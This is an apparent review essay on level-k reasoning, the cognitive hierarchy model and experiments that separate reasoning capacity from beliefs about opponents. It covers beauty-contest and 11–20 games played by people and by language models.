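# Reasoning depth and beliefs about opponents in language models' strategic play

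## Level-k reasoning and the games used to measure it

Level-k theory describes players who try to outguess one another but reason only a few steps about what the others will do. Economists developed it in the 1990s to explain experiments with people, and researchers now use it to assess how language models play. Much of that work relies on the beauty contest, a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to a fixed fraction p of the average wins. If p is two-thirds and a language model picks 22, the guess is consistent with two steps of reasoning from an average of 50, since two-thirds of 50 is about 33 and two-thirds of 33 is 22.

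Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the two-thirds game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. Each size's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, and 22 was among them. Teo places 22 at "level 2". Whether that label measures how far the model can think depends on how the theory defines a level.

### Best responses and the ladder

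A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the player expects the others to do. In the beauty contest, the winning target is p times the average guess. If p is 2/3, a player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33, and one who expects an average of 33 should guess about 22.

The chain starts with the level-0 player, who does not reason about others and picks at random or chooses an obvious number. The theory puts the starting point at 50, the average of random picks and the middle of the range. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and so on. With p = 2/3, the guesses run 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and onward towards 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, proposed the general formula 50p^k for the guess of a player who takes k steps.

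*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives sample remarks by players advising a teammate. The level-1 speaker expects everyone to land around 50 to 55 and suggests something like 35. A level-2 speaker supposes that others start from 60 and will therefore play 40, and proposes two-thirds of 40, or 26.7. This speaker took exactly two steps, but the answer is well above the formula's 22.2 because the reasoning started from 60 instead of 50.

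The formula also only approximates a best response. A player's own guess counts towards the average, so in a group of 15 whose other members average 50, the number that exactly hits the target is 32.6, not 33.3. Nagel noted the difference, judged it small, and saw no sign that players tried to compute it. There can also be more than one best response. If the 14 others all pick 50, any whole number from 14 to 49 wins. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) therefore uses "best guess" to mean the target itself.

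At the far end of the ladder sits the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own alone. For any p below 1 it has everyone choosing 0. To see why nothing else will do, take any outcome in which somebody picks a positive number and look at the highest pick. The target lies below it, so whoever made that pick could improve their chances by going lower. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium in the two-thirds game, as Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, point out. This needs a group of at least four.)

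Eliminating bad guesses from the top also leads to 0, and is easy to confuse with the ladder. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everybody sees this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, then none above 29.6, and so on. This procedure needs no belief about random players. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) scores language models on the ladder 50, 33.33, 22.22, 14.81 and attributes those numbers to elimination, but elimination starts from 100 and gives different numbers. The distinction can affect how a guess is interpreted. The largest model in Teo's study answered 44.44 at every temperature setting, which falls between level 0 and level 1 on the ladder but is exactly two steps of elimination from 100. We cannot tell from the number alone which calculation, if either, the model performed.

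### What Nagel's players did

Nagel ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. Each group played four rounds with the same p. The first round gives the clearest evidence about reasoning, because the players had not yet seen anyone's choices.

The 67 players in the sessions with p = 2/3 made first guesses that averaged 36.73. Nobody chose 0, and one in ten guessed above 67, which is higher than the target can be. Nagel sorted the guesses into bands around each step of reasoning, and almost half fell into the bands for one step (30 to 37) and two steps (20 to 25). Few players went as far as three steps. Given the group's guesses, the best number was about 25, so players who took two steps did nearly as well as possible.

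The average guess also changed with p. It dropped to 27 with p = 1/2 and rose to 60 with p = 4/3, where each step of reasoning raises the guess instead of lowering it. The p = 4/3 game gives some reason to trust 50 as the starting point, because a player who started at 100 would stay there at every step, yet the choices clustered below 100. Guesses fell towards 0 over the later rounds of the two-thirds game, but players did not seem to be reasoning more deeply. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, remained two steps.

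### Cognitive hierarchy

A group like Nagel's contains players who reason to different depths, and a thoughtful player might expect this. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) models this expectation with a step-k player who best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, whereas a level-k player best responds only to the level just below.

The mixture comes from a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, τ, equal to the average number of steps in the population. The share of players who take k steps is

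f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A step-k player has the proportions of the lower levels right but does not realise that anyone else thinks as far as they do. They cut the distribution off at k−1 and scale up what is left, so the weight on level h becomes

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

With τ = 1.5, a value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting play in new games, f(0) is 0.223 and f(1) is 0.335. A step-2 player assumes that all opponents belong to these two groups, so their shares are rescaled to 40% and 60%. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. Repeating the calculation for higher steps gives the last column below.

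| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The level-k guesses keep falling as the level rises. The cognitive hierarchy guesses level off just above 22.3, because each higher level adds fewer players to respond to. So the model that picked 22 is a level-2 player under level-k, but under cognitive hierarchy it could have taken anywhere from five steps to fifty.

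Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy are closely related. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) writes both as one formula with an adjustable discount on the levels further below the player. A total discount leaves only the level just below, which gives level-k, and no discount gives the cognitive hierarchy. Camerer and colleagues found that level-k fits the human data about as well as their cognitive hierarchy, which they preferred partly because level-k makes implausible predictions in some other games. They also found that τ depends a good deal on who is playing, with values of 1.1 for Nagel's German students, 2.8 for a group of portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists.

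### Two players, and more than two

With only two players, the lower guess always wins the beauty contest. The average of two numbers is halfway between them, so two-thirds of the average is closer to the lower one. Choosing 0 therefore beats every positive number and ties with another 0. This makes 0 weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than any alternative and sometimes does better.

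The argument fails with a third player. Suppose the other two pick 30 and 90. If you choose 0, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, so the player at 30 wins. If you choose 32, the average is about 50.7, the target is 33.8, and you win. The best number is now between the other two, and you need some idea of what they will do to find it. A positive guess in the larger game may therefore come from a player who understands the equilibrium but doubts that the others will play it. Such doubt does not justify a positive guess in the two-player game.

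Most people don't recognize that 0 is the best choice in the two-player version. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) had first-year students in Barcelona play it, and only 13 of 132 chose 0 in the first round. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts this result poorly. It implies that anyone who reasons at least one step should choose 0, which at τ = 1.5 means about 78% of players. The usual level-k choices of 33.3 and 22.2 are also a poor standard of good play in this version, because neither is the best reply to a single random opponent.

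### The 11–20 game

In the beauty contest, any change in the mix of opponents a player expects shifts the best guess, so it is hard to infer a player's level from their choice. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to avoid this problem. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

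The obvious and safe request, 20, serves as level 0. Against somebody who asks for 20, a request of 19 pays 39 shekels. So a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20. Because the best replies form a loop, there is no Nash equilibrium in which each player makes one fixed request. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, requesting 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests then earns 20 shekels on average.

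In the beauty contest, expecting 40% of opponents at level 0 and 60% at level 1 moved the player's guess from 22.2 to 26.7. In the 11–20 game, a player with the same belief still asks for 18, because that is worth 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30 shekels, while asking for 19 is worth 19 + 0.4 × 20 = 27. Asking for 18 remains best for anyone who expects more than 52.5% of opponents to ask for 19.

Of the 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who played this version, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in the equilibrium lottery. Most of them later explained their choice in level-k terms. Those who asked for 11 to 16 often described their request as a guess. Every request in this game matches some level by definition, so a very low request is poor evidence that a player reasoned through many steps.

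### One number for depth and belief

All of these ladders rest on an assumption about players' beliefs, which in the standard theory is that a level-k player is certain everyone else is at exactly level k−1. Arad and Rubinstein call this extreme in the case of the beauty contest, where a player who is only fairly sure should choose quite differently. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, object to basing a whole ladder on a single belief and support this with an experiment. They gave people two games for which level-k predicts the same choice at every level. The players' choices differed between the games, although their average beliefs about one another hardly changed.

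The cognitive hierarchy loosens the assumption without removing it, since a step-k player still expects everyone else to stop earlier, in proportions set by k and τ. Studies of language models have adopted the standard form of the assumption. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, define a player at level k+1 as one who expects an opponent at level k. Nagel had linked behaviour and belief in the same way three decades earlier, with a higher step meaning both more strategic behaviour and a belief that the other players were more strategic too.

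Level-k theory thus uses a single number for both a player's reasoning depth and its beliefs about its opponents. Under this account, the model that picked 22 took two steps because it expected everyone else to take one. The theory has no separate category for a player that could reason much further but expects little of its opponents.

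## Reasoning capacity, belief about the opponent, and observed level

Describing such a player requires three quantities instead of one. Reasoning capacity is the largest number of best-response steps that a player can carry out in a given game. Believed opponent depth is the level at which the player expects its opponents to play. Observed level is the level that the player's move matches, whatever produced the move, and it is the only one of the three that an experimenter sees.

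For a player who climbs the ladder and acts on what it believes, a short rule links the three:

observed level = min(capacity, believed opponent depth + 1)

A player who expects level-1 opponents does best at level 2, even if they could reason further. A player who can take only two steps of reasoning also plays at level 2 when they expect level-4 opponents, because they cannot work out the level-5 reply. Both results follow from a theory of how people approach unfamiliar games that Alaoui and Penta (2014) developed in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* to separate players' reasoning from their beliefs about opponents.

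### Capacity as a weighing of cost and benefit

In Alaoui and Penta's account, a player starts from an anchor, the move they would make with no strategic understanding, and works upwards one best response at a time. Each step k has a cost, c(k), which reflects the player's ability, and a value, v(k), which depends on the payoffs of the game. The player goes on as long as the next step is worth at least what it costs. Capacity is therefore the first k for which

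c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1)

and it is unlimited if there is no such k.

Suppose that every step of reasoning is worth 5 and that the steps cost 2, 4, 7, 1, 1 and so on. The player stops after two steps, because the third costs more than it is worth. If each step is worth 8 instead, the same player never stops. Costs could well rise and then fall like this in the 11–20 game. It takes some effort to see that 19 beats 20 and 18 beats 19, but anyone who notices the pattern can continue with almost no effort. The player who stopped after two steps never discovers this, because they consider only the next step and cannot take into account an insight they have not yet had. Alaoui and Penta use this calculation to describe how a player's understanding varies with the stakes, and do not suppose that anyone actually performs it.

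The value of a reasoning step does not depend on who the opponent is. A player who works out that 19 is the best reply to 20 learns the same thing against any opponent. A new opponent can therefore change the player's belief but not their capacity, while a larger bonus can raise capacity. Comparisons of this kind need games that are equally hard to think about. The 11–20 game is equally hard with a bonus of 20 or 80, but a high-stakes game of chess is harder as well as more valuable.

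### From capacity to a move

A player with a capacity of C steps can think through opponents only up to level C − 1. If the opponent would play at level B, the player pictures it at the smaller of B and C − 1. The player then replies one level higher, at the smaller of B + 1 and C. For example, a player with a capacity of 4 plays at level 2 against a level-1 opponent, leaving two steps unused, and at level 4 against a level-6 opponent.

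The rule makes the effect of stakes hard to interpret. Against a weaker opponent, raising only the player's own stakes may increase the player's capacity without changing its move. Raising only the opponent's stakes can raise the player's observed level without changing its capacity, because the player expects the opponent to think harder. An experiment that raises the stakes for everyone mixes the two effects.

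A player's choice also depends on what they think the opponent believes about them. Take a player with a capacity of 5 who thinks the opponent can manage three steps. If the player also thinks the opponent respects their ability, they expect level-3 play and choose level 4. If they think the opponent takes them for a one-step thinker, they expect level-2 play and choose level 3. Once the opponent rates the player as at least an equal, a higher opinion changes nothing, because the opponent is already playing at their own limit.

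A stronger opponent's low opinion of the player has the same effect. An opponent capable of eight steps who expects a one-step thinker will play at level 2, and the best reply is level 3. Believed opponent depth must therefore mean the level at which the player expects the opponent to play, which may be well below the level the opponent could reach. Telling a language model that it faces game theorists need not make it play more deeply, because game theorists who expect novices should guess well above 0.

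### Three players who all guess 22

Three players in the two-thirds beauty contest could all guess 22 for different reasons. One can reason at most two steps and expects opponents at level 1 or deeper. Another could take any number of steps but expects level-1 opponents. The third has read that 22 is a good answer and repeats it. Zhang and Sarkar consider this kind of recall a serious problem for tests of language models, whose training data presumably include decades of published results on the standard games.

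Suppose we now tell each of them that the opponents are experts, and anyone who understands the description expects level-4 play. In a second case, we tell them instead that the opponents choose at random.

| Player | No description | Experts (level 4) | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can take only two steps | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| Can take any number, expects level 1 | 22 | 7 | 33 |
| Repeats a remembered answer | 22 | 22 | 22 |

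We need both descriptions to tell all three players apart. Against experts, the two-step player looks the same as the one reciting an answer, and against random choosers, it looks the same as the one with unlimited capacity.

A player could still pass from memory. One who has learned that the answer is 33 against random players and close to 0 against experts will adjust in the right direction without reasoning about the opponents. Zhang and Sarkar change the games to prevent this. In their version of the 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and earn the main bonus for asking for exactly two less than the other player, so the published answers are no longer best.

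They also point out that a move in a game can reveal depth only if every level up to the deepest one of interest leads to a different move. Some games used to test language models fail this condition. In a simple bargaining game where two players claim items from a shared pool, the best reply to any claim is to take everything that is left. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims the remainder, and a level-2 player claims the original bundle again, which makes levels 0 and 2 impossible to tell apart.

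When the condition is met, the observed level is unambiguous, but it could still reflect either the model's reasoning capacity or its belief about the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar therefore also give the model information about how deeply its opponent plays, so that only one depth is correct.

### What an experimenter can infer

Under the rule, a player observed at level 2 has a capacity of at least 2 and a believed opponent depth of at least 1, and at least one of the two equals its minimum. The observed level is therefore only a lower bound on capacity. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, make this point about people and trace it to Ohtsubo and Rapoport, who noted in 2006 that subjects who work out the equilibrium will generally not play to their full depth, since they do not assume that everyone else is as smart. Chen and colleagues pair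 people with computer players known to be fully rational, so that belief no longer limits the observed level and capacity should determine the move.

Changing the opponent allows a stronger inference. If a player moves from level 2 to level 4 when the opponent becomes stronger, their capacity is at least 4, so they must have played at level 2 before because they expected level-1 opponents. This assumes that the new opponent changed the player's belief and not how much the player thought. The assumption needs checking with language models, because a prompt that mentions experts might also lead a model to write a longer chain of reasoning.

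If a player's move doesn't change when their opponents are described as experts, the reason is unclear. The player may have reached the limit of their capacity or may be repeating a remembered answer. They may also be able to reason further but see no reason to expect deeper play, either because the description means little to them or because they think the experts will underestimate them. And a player who already guesses 0 in the beauty contest cannot guess any lower. Shallower play against a weaker opponent is easier to interpret because it shows that the player responds to the description, but it does not show how many steps of reasoning they could have taken.

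All of these inferences assume that players act on their beliefs, but language models may not. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the quality of the models' actions did not track the accuracy of their beliefs about the opponent.

### An opponent who thinks further than the player can

Under Alaoui and Penta's rule, a player who faces a deeper thinker plays at their own limit. People may not do this, because a two-step player who knows that the opponent reasons further also knows that their own model of the opponent is wrong. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) designed a pair of games to test how such a player behaves.

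In the simpler game, the opponent has one move that is best whatever the player does. A player who trusts the opponent to choose it can secure exactly $12. In the other game, no player has such a move, but anyone who reasons up the ladder expects the opponent to choose one of two of their four moves, and can then expect to earn more than $12. A ladder reasoner should therefore value this game more. A player who believes the opponent is rational but cannot predict their move may prefer the simpler game. For example, if all four of the opponent's moves in the other game seem equally likely, the player's best move earns only $9 on average.

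Halevy and colleagues had 235 students in Toronto choose moves in these games and then state how much each game was worth to them. Of the 343 choices that showed strategic thinking in the simpler game, 55% came from players who valued that game at least as highly as the other, which the ladder rules out. The share was 64% among players whose valuations showed confidence that the opponent was rational. The result does not depend on a narrow view of level-0 or level-1 play, because the test allowed any starting move that a player's own payoffs could justify, such as the one with the highest possible prize or the best average.

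This is good evidence that many people do not reason up a ladder, but weaker evidence that a smarter opponent is the cause. Each student faced both an undergraduate and an economics PhD student. About 72% ranked the games the same way against both. Another 12.5% fitted the ladder only against the undergraduate, as expected if they felt outmatched by the PhD student, but 16% fitted it only against the PhD student.

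The problem also makes deeper play weaker evidence of greater capacity. A two-step player who hears that the others are experts might assume that experts will guess lower than anything the player can work out, and so lower their own guess from 22 to 15. The new guess matches level 3, but the player has not taken a third step of reasoning. This shortcut works in the beauty contest because every extra step lowers the guess. Zhang and Sarkar designed a five-player ring game in which it fails. The best replies run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a player who just keeps going lower soon stops matching them.

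### Mixed opponents

The rule uses one number for how deeply a player believes opponents reason, but a player may expect opponents at several levels. Suppose a player with plenty of capacity thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 3. In the beauty contest, the player expects an average of about 32.4, halfway between 50 and 14.8, and guesses 21.6. This is very close to the level-2 guess, even though the player expects no level-1 opponents.

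In the 11–20 game, the same belief means that the opponent is equally likely to ask for 20 or 17. Asking for 19 is worth 19 + 0.5 × 20 = 29, while asking for 16 is worth 16 + 0.5 × 20 = 26, so the player asks for 19 and appears to be at level 1. The observed level can therefore differ between two games even when capacity and belief are the same.

With mixed opponents, the player's best response to the whole mixture replaces "believed opponent depth + 1". The lower bound on capacity still holds in both of these examples, because the player had to think through level-3 opponents to arrive at moves that look like level 2 and level 1.

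### Disputed anchors

A player's level is the number of reasoning steps from a starting point, so it depends on which starting point is assumed. A guess of 22 takes two steps from 50, three from 75 and only one from 33. If the player might have started at 33, the guess shows only that their capacity is at least 1. Chen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people playing the same beauty contest differ in what they expect of level-0 players. Their own measure avoids this problem by counting how many rounds of eliminating bad moves a choice survives.

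The problem affects the 11–20 game less, because 19 is the best reply to a random request as well as to 20. Telling players that their opponents choose at random can also help, because it fixes the starting point. This is another reason to include that condition alongside the one with experts.

Liu and Ziegler (2025) prove in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* that if players may start from any anchor and hold any belief about which lower levels they face, the theory rules out only moves that are never a best reply. Every request in the 11–20 game is a best reply to some other request, so under these assumptions no request could count as evidence for or against any level above 0. In an earlier draft, they describe the theorem as essentially an impossibility result for experimentalists.

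### Limited depth as a matter of belief

Liu and Ziegler's larger aim is to restate level-k theory in terms of beliefs alone. For each player, they track the order of reasoning, n, which counts the layers of "they think that I think" the player works through, and the type, k, which is a label that carries no assumption about ability. Two restrictions define the label: a player of type k is certain that the opponent's type is lower than k, and expects a type-0 opponent to play the anchor. Every player is rational, knows these restrictions, and can reason without limit.

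Under these assumptions, players of type k behave as if they stopped reasoning after k steps. A type-1 player expects the anchor and replies to it, and further reasoning does not change that reply. A type-2 player expects only types 0 and 1, whose behaviour is settled after one step, so reasoning beyond a second step cannot affect the choice. By induction, reasoning beyond k steps does not change the set of moves open to type k. Players with unlimited reasoning capacity therefore produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to limited capacity.

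The proof casts doubt on reading fitted levels as a measure of ability. If an experiment places most people at levels 1 and 2, that may reflect what they expect of one another. Liu and Ziegler cite a similar view from Crawford and colleagues, who think people stop early mainly because they expect others to. The proof shows only that low-level choices cannot establish that real players' capacity is limited; it does not show that their capacity is unlimited.

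The reformulation also differs from Alaoui and Penta's model on what happens when capacity runs out. Under the min rule, a player who can take two steps and expects a deep opponent plays exactly the level-2 move. In Liu and Ziegler's version of level-k, a player whose order of reasoning falls short of their type could make any move that survives n rounds of elimination. Applied to the two-thirds beauty contest, this version allows any guess up to 44 after two rounds. The prediction is much less precise, but it can account for the players in Toronto who trusted their opponent to be rational and could not say what the opponent would do.

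Experiments suggest that beliefs about opponents explain much of people's shallow play. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, give the example of an attorney who may doubt a frequent opponent's rationality because of past cases, but can still think at length about what that opponent will do. To look for such players, they relabelled one player's moves between two otherwise identical games. A subject who expects that player to follow some method, rational or not, should expect the player's choice to change with the labels. At least 60% of subjects carried their reasoning about others' methods further than their assumption that others were rational, so a lack of ability cannot explain why these subjects stopped assuming rationality where they did.

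Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020), in *Reasoning about others’ reasoning*, used a tutorial and changes of opponent to separate the effects of reasoning capacity from those of beliefs about opponents. They found that capacity was the binding limit for a large fraction of subjects in some treatments, and concluded that neither cognitive limits nor beliefs alone account for level-k behaviour.

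## How experiments with people separate capacity from belief

To find out whether reasoning capacity or belief about the opponent determines a person's move, experimenters change one and try to hold the other fixed. They have given people different opponents, taught them the game, paired them with machines that play rationally, and changed the order of play.

### Changing the opponent

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012), Agranov, Potamites and colleagues ran the two-thirds beauty contest with 329 students in New York and Vancouver, in groups of eight with a $10 prize. Some students played one another. Others faced seven economics graduate students who were trained in such games and had already made their choices. A third set faced seven computers that picked numbers at random.

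The median guess was 33 against fellow students and 27 against the graduate students. Nobody guessed below 1 against fellow students, but 10% did against the graduate students. The median against the computers was also 33, but the guesses were closer together. About 49% were between 30 and 37, the range for one step of reasoning, compared with 25% against fellow students. This fits the idea that people who can reason further gain nothing from doing so against random players.

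The computers also allow a test of capacity, because students have no reason to hold different beliefs about how the computers will behave. The best guess is 31.8, or 33.3 for someone who forgets that their own number counts. Since 51% of students guessed outside the band, Agranov and colleagues conclude that about half the population cannot take a single step of reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for a classroom exercise that took less than ten minutes, since some students may not have tried.

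Another 54 students made eight guesses each, one for every mix of seven opponents from all computers to all graduate students. About 43% lowered their guesses as graduate students replaced computers, from an average of 34 to 16. Since 16 is two-thirds of 24, they seem to have expected the graduate students to guess about 24, which is close to level 2. Another 44% changed their guesses without a pattern and averaged about 45 against any group. A further 9% made the same guess every time, averaging 31.6, as a player who can take exactly one step of reasoning would.

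So beliefs affected the play of at least four in ten students. But we can't tell from their lower guesses how far they could reason, because some may have just assumed that graduate students guess lower.

Alaoui and Penta changed the opponent's label instead. They divided 120 students in Barcelona into two groups, using field of study (humanities, or mathematics and sciences) in some sessions and scores on a test of strategic reasoning in others. The students played a version of the 11–20 game with an extra 10 tokens for a tie. This makes 11 the best reply to 11, so the chain of best replies stops there instead of returning to 20.

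Both groups asked for lower numbers when they faced a science student or a high scorer. They evidently regarded these students as the stronger players. In the rest of this section, "stronger" and "weaker" refer to how the players regarded the two groups.

### Holding the opponent's expectations fixed

A new label for the opponent can change two beliefs at once. A science student may expect a humanities student to reason less, but may also expect them to try harder against a scientist. *Reasoning about others' reasoning* separates these beliefs with a "replacement method". The experimenters told the science student that two humanities students had played each other, and that the science student would play against the number one of them had picked. This holds fixed what the opponent expected, what the opponent thought their own opponent expected, and so on. The graduate students in New York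 had also played only among themselves.

The stronger students asked for higher numbers under replacement than when they faced a weaker student directly, so they expected weaker students to play more deeply against a strong opponent than against each other. The weaker students asked for much the same numbers in both cases, which makes sense if they had already reached their limit and could not respond to even deeper play by a stronger opponent.

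The method can also separate the effect of higher stakes on players' own thinking from the effect on their beliefs about opponents. In a second experiment, 60 students without labels first played with a bonus of 20 tokens for undercutting the other player by one. The experimenters then raised each student's own bonus to 80, but matched them against a number chosen in a 20-token game between two other people. Requests fell by 0.52 on average, which narrowly missed the 5% threshold for significance. When the opponent's bonus also rose to 80, requests fell by another 0.55. The first drop must come from the students' own thinking, since nothing about the opponent had changed. The second comes from their belief that opponents with more at stake would think harder, so belief accounted for about half of the total effect.

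### Teaching the game

The tutorial method raises a player's capacity without changing the opponent's. After a dozen rounds, 80 of the 120 labelled students read a short explanation of the steps from 20 down to 11. It contained no information about what people actually choose. These students then played against opponents who had not seen the explanation.

A student who asked for 17 only because they expected their opponent to ask for 18 has no reason to change their request after the tutorial. If a student then asks for a lower number, their capacity must have limited them before.

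| Student and untaught opponent | Average change in request after the tutorial |
|---|---|
| Weaker student, stronger opponent | −1.92 |
| Weaker student, weaker opponent | −0.85 |
| Stronger student, stronger opponent | −0.71 |
| Stronger student, weaker opponent | −0.32 (not significant) |
| Unlabelled student, unlabelled opponent | −0.22 (not significant) |

Capacity mattered most when people thought their opponent was better than they were, and had no clear effect when they thought their opponent was worse. The unlabelled students also changed little, which suggests that they had stopped reasoning because they expected shallow play from an unknown opponent.

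The change in requests after the tutorial ranged from large to negligible depending on the kind of opponent, which is evidence against two other explanations. The tutorial names 11 as the answer for perfectly rational players, which might have nudged people towards it. The tutorial also came after many earlier rounds, and guesses in the beauty contest can drift down with repetition even when players get no feedback. Either effect should have lowered requests against every kind of opponent.

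Beliefs about opponents still mattered after the tutorial. Taught students in both groups asked for about one token less against a stronger untaught opponent than against a weaker one. Against opponents who had also seen the tutorial, 48% of the stronger students and 55% of the weaker ones asked for 11. The others had read the whole argument and knew that their opponent had too, so presumably most of them doubted that the opponent would follow it.

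The tutorial should remove the capacity limit completely, so it should shift requests at least as much as a larger bonus does. But among the unlabelled students, the tutorial shifted requests by 0.22 and the bonus shifted them by 0.52. Although this difference is within the noise, it makes it less certain that only belief limited these students. The study also reports average changes, so it doesn't show what share of people had reached their limit.

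### Opponents known to be rational

Chen and colleagues tried to remove beliefs about opponents as a reason for people to stop reasoning early. They analysed data from 293 students in Taiwan who played two kinds of games against computers. The students were told that the computers aim to earn as much as possible, believe that everyone else does too, and believe that everyone knows this about the computers, but not what the computers would choose. In a second condition, the same students played against choices that other students had made.

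One game was a ring game with four players, each with a table of payoffs. Player 1's payoff depends on player 2's move, player 2's on player 3's, and player 3's on player 4's. Player 4 has one move that is best whatever anyone else does. A person who can find only that move is at level 1. Someone who also chooses correctly as player 3, by working out what player 4 will do, is at level 2, and so on up to level 4. The other was a two-player guessing game in which each player earns more the closer their number is to a fraction of the other's.

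Students reasoned more deeply against the computers. The share who reached the top level rose from 15% to 25% in the ring games and from 16% to 30% in the guessing games. But even against the computers, at least 70% of students fell short of the top level when they had every reason to reason further, which is direct evidence of limited capacity.

Chen and colleagues also compared each student's level in the two conditions. In the ring games, 35% of students reached a higher level against computers than against human choices, so their beliefs about people had limited their play. Another 38% stayed at the same level below the top, as people at the limit of their capacity would. In the guessing games, the shares were 28% and 42%. These figures are rough because 17% of students in the ring games and 15% in the guessing games played at a lower level against the computers, which neither capacity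 nor belief explains. Some of the increases are probably noise too.

Caution may explain part of the difference between how students played against computers and how they played against people. In one of the ring games, every player except player 4 could earn nothing from the equilibrium move if the others played differently. More students chose the move with the best guaranteed payoff when they faced human choices than when they faced computers. These students may have been able to work out the equilibrium but found it too risky.

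### Letting one player see the others' moves

Telling people that an opponent is skilled works only if they all understand the description the same way. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, avoids this problem by changing the rules of the ring game.

Someone at level 2 chooses correctly as player 4 and player 3 but not as player 2. They may be unable to work through three people's decisions, or they may doubt that player 3 has thought about player 4. To find out which, Jin lets player 3 move last, after seeing player 4's move. Player 3 then only has to pick the highest payoff against a known move, which over 95% of subjects managed. Player 2 still has to work through all three decisions, but no longer has to trust player 3 to anticipate player 4's move. A correct choice as player 2 now means that the person's belief about player 3 was holding them back, while a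 wrong one means that they can't work through the three decisions.

Jin used data from 179 students at Berkeley. Of the 50 at level 2, capacity limited 21 and belief 21. Of the 39 at level 3, capacity limited 20 and belief 15. The remaining 12 across both levels fitted neither description. Jin writes in the summary that more than half of the people at these levels had reached the limit of their ability, but the counts give 41 of 89, or 46%, and 53% if we exclude the 12 who could not be classified. The design cannot separate the two explanations for people at level 1 or level 4.

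Jin thinks these figures may understate the role of capacity, since watching someone react to a known move might prompt people to reason further than they otherwise would. Careless play could instead make the figures overstate it. Jin's method assumes that people make the same choice whenever they face the same problem, but Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three-quarters of subjects changed their choices between two identical ring games.

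The classification seems to reflect a real difference between people. Jin gave all participants three short questions with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether people check their intuitions. Among people at level 2, those limited by belief scored much better than those limited by capacity. At level 3 and above, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

### How the results compare

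| Study | Limited by capacity | Limited by belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agranov and colleagues, 54 students with mixed opponents | 53% (44% without a pattern, 9% with a constant guess) | 43% |
| *Reasoning about others’ reasoning*, 140 taught students | No share given; clearest against stronger opponents | No share given; clearest against weaker or unlabelled opponents |
| Chen and colleagues, 293 students | 38% in ring games, 42% in guessing games | 35% in ring games, 28% in guessing games |
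| Jin, 89 students at levels 2 and 3 | 46% | 40% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The first column contains people who showed at most one step of reasoning in Agranov and colleagues' study, but people who had already taken two or three steps in Jin's. Both limits are nevertheless common across the studies.

Estimates of how many people cannot reason strategically at all differ widely. Agranov and colleagues put the share at about half of their New York students. When students in Taiwan played against computers, fewer than 1% failed to reach level 1 in the ring games and 15% failed in the guessing games. Much of the gap probably arises because the New York students had to land within a narrow band around the right answer, while the Taiwanese students only had to avoid choices that could never be best.

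The tutorial and ring-game results also differ for ordinary opponents. The unlabelled students in Barcelona hardly changed after the tutorial, whereas nearly half of Jin's subjects at levels 2 and 3 had reached their limit. This difference may be due to the games. Each step in the 11–20 game means subtracting one, but a ring game requires people to trace choices through several tables, and Jin gave them 60 seconds. A sizeable minority of the Barcelona students could also have been at their limit before the tutorial. If a fifth of the students had moved three levels and the rest had not moved, the average change would be 0.6 levels, which is within the study's margin of error.

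### Whether depth is stable across games

If capacity were a fixed trait, we could measure it in one game and use it to predict play in another. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014) found no correlation between people's estimated levels of reasoning in two families of games. But their subjects played against other people, so differing beliefs about their opponents could have hidden a stable capacity.

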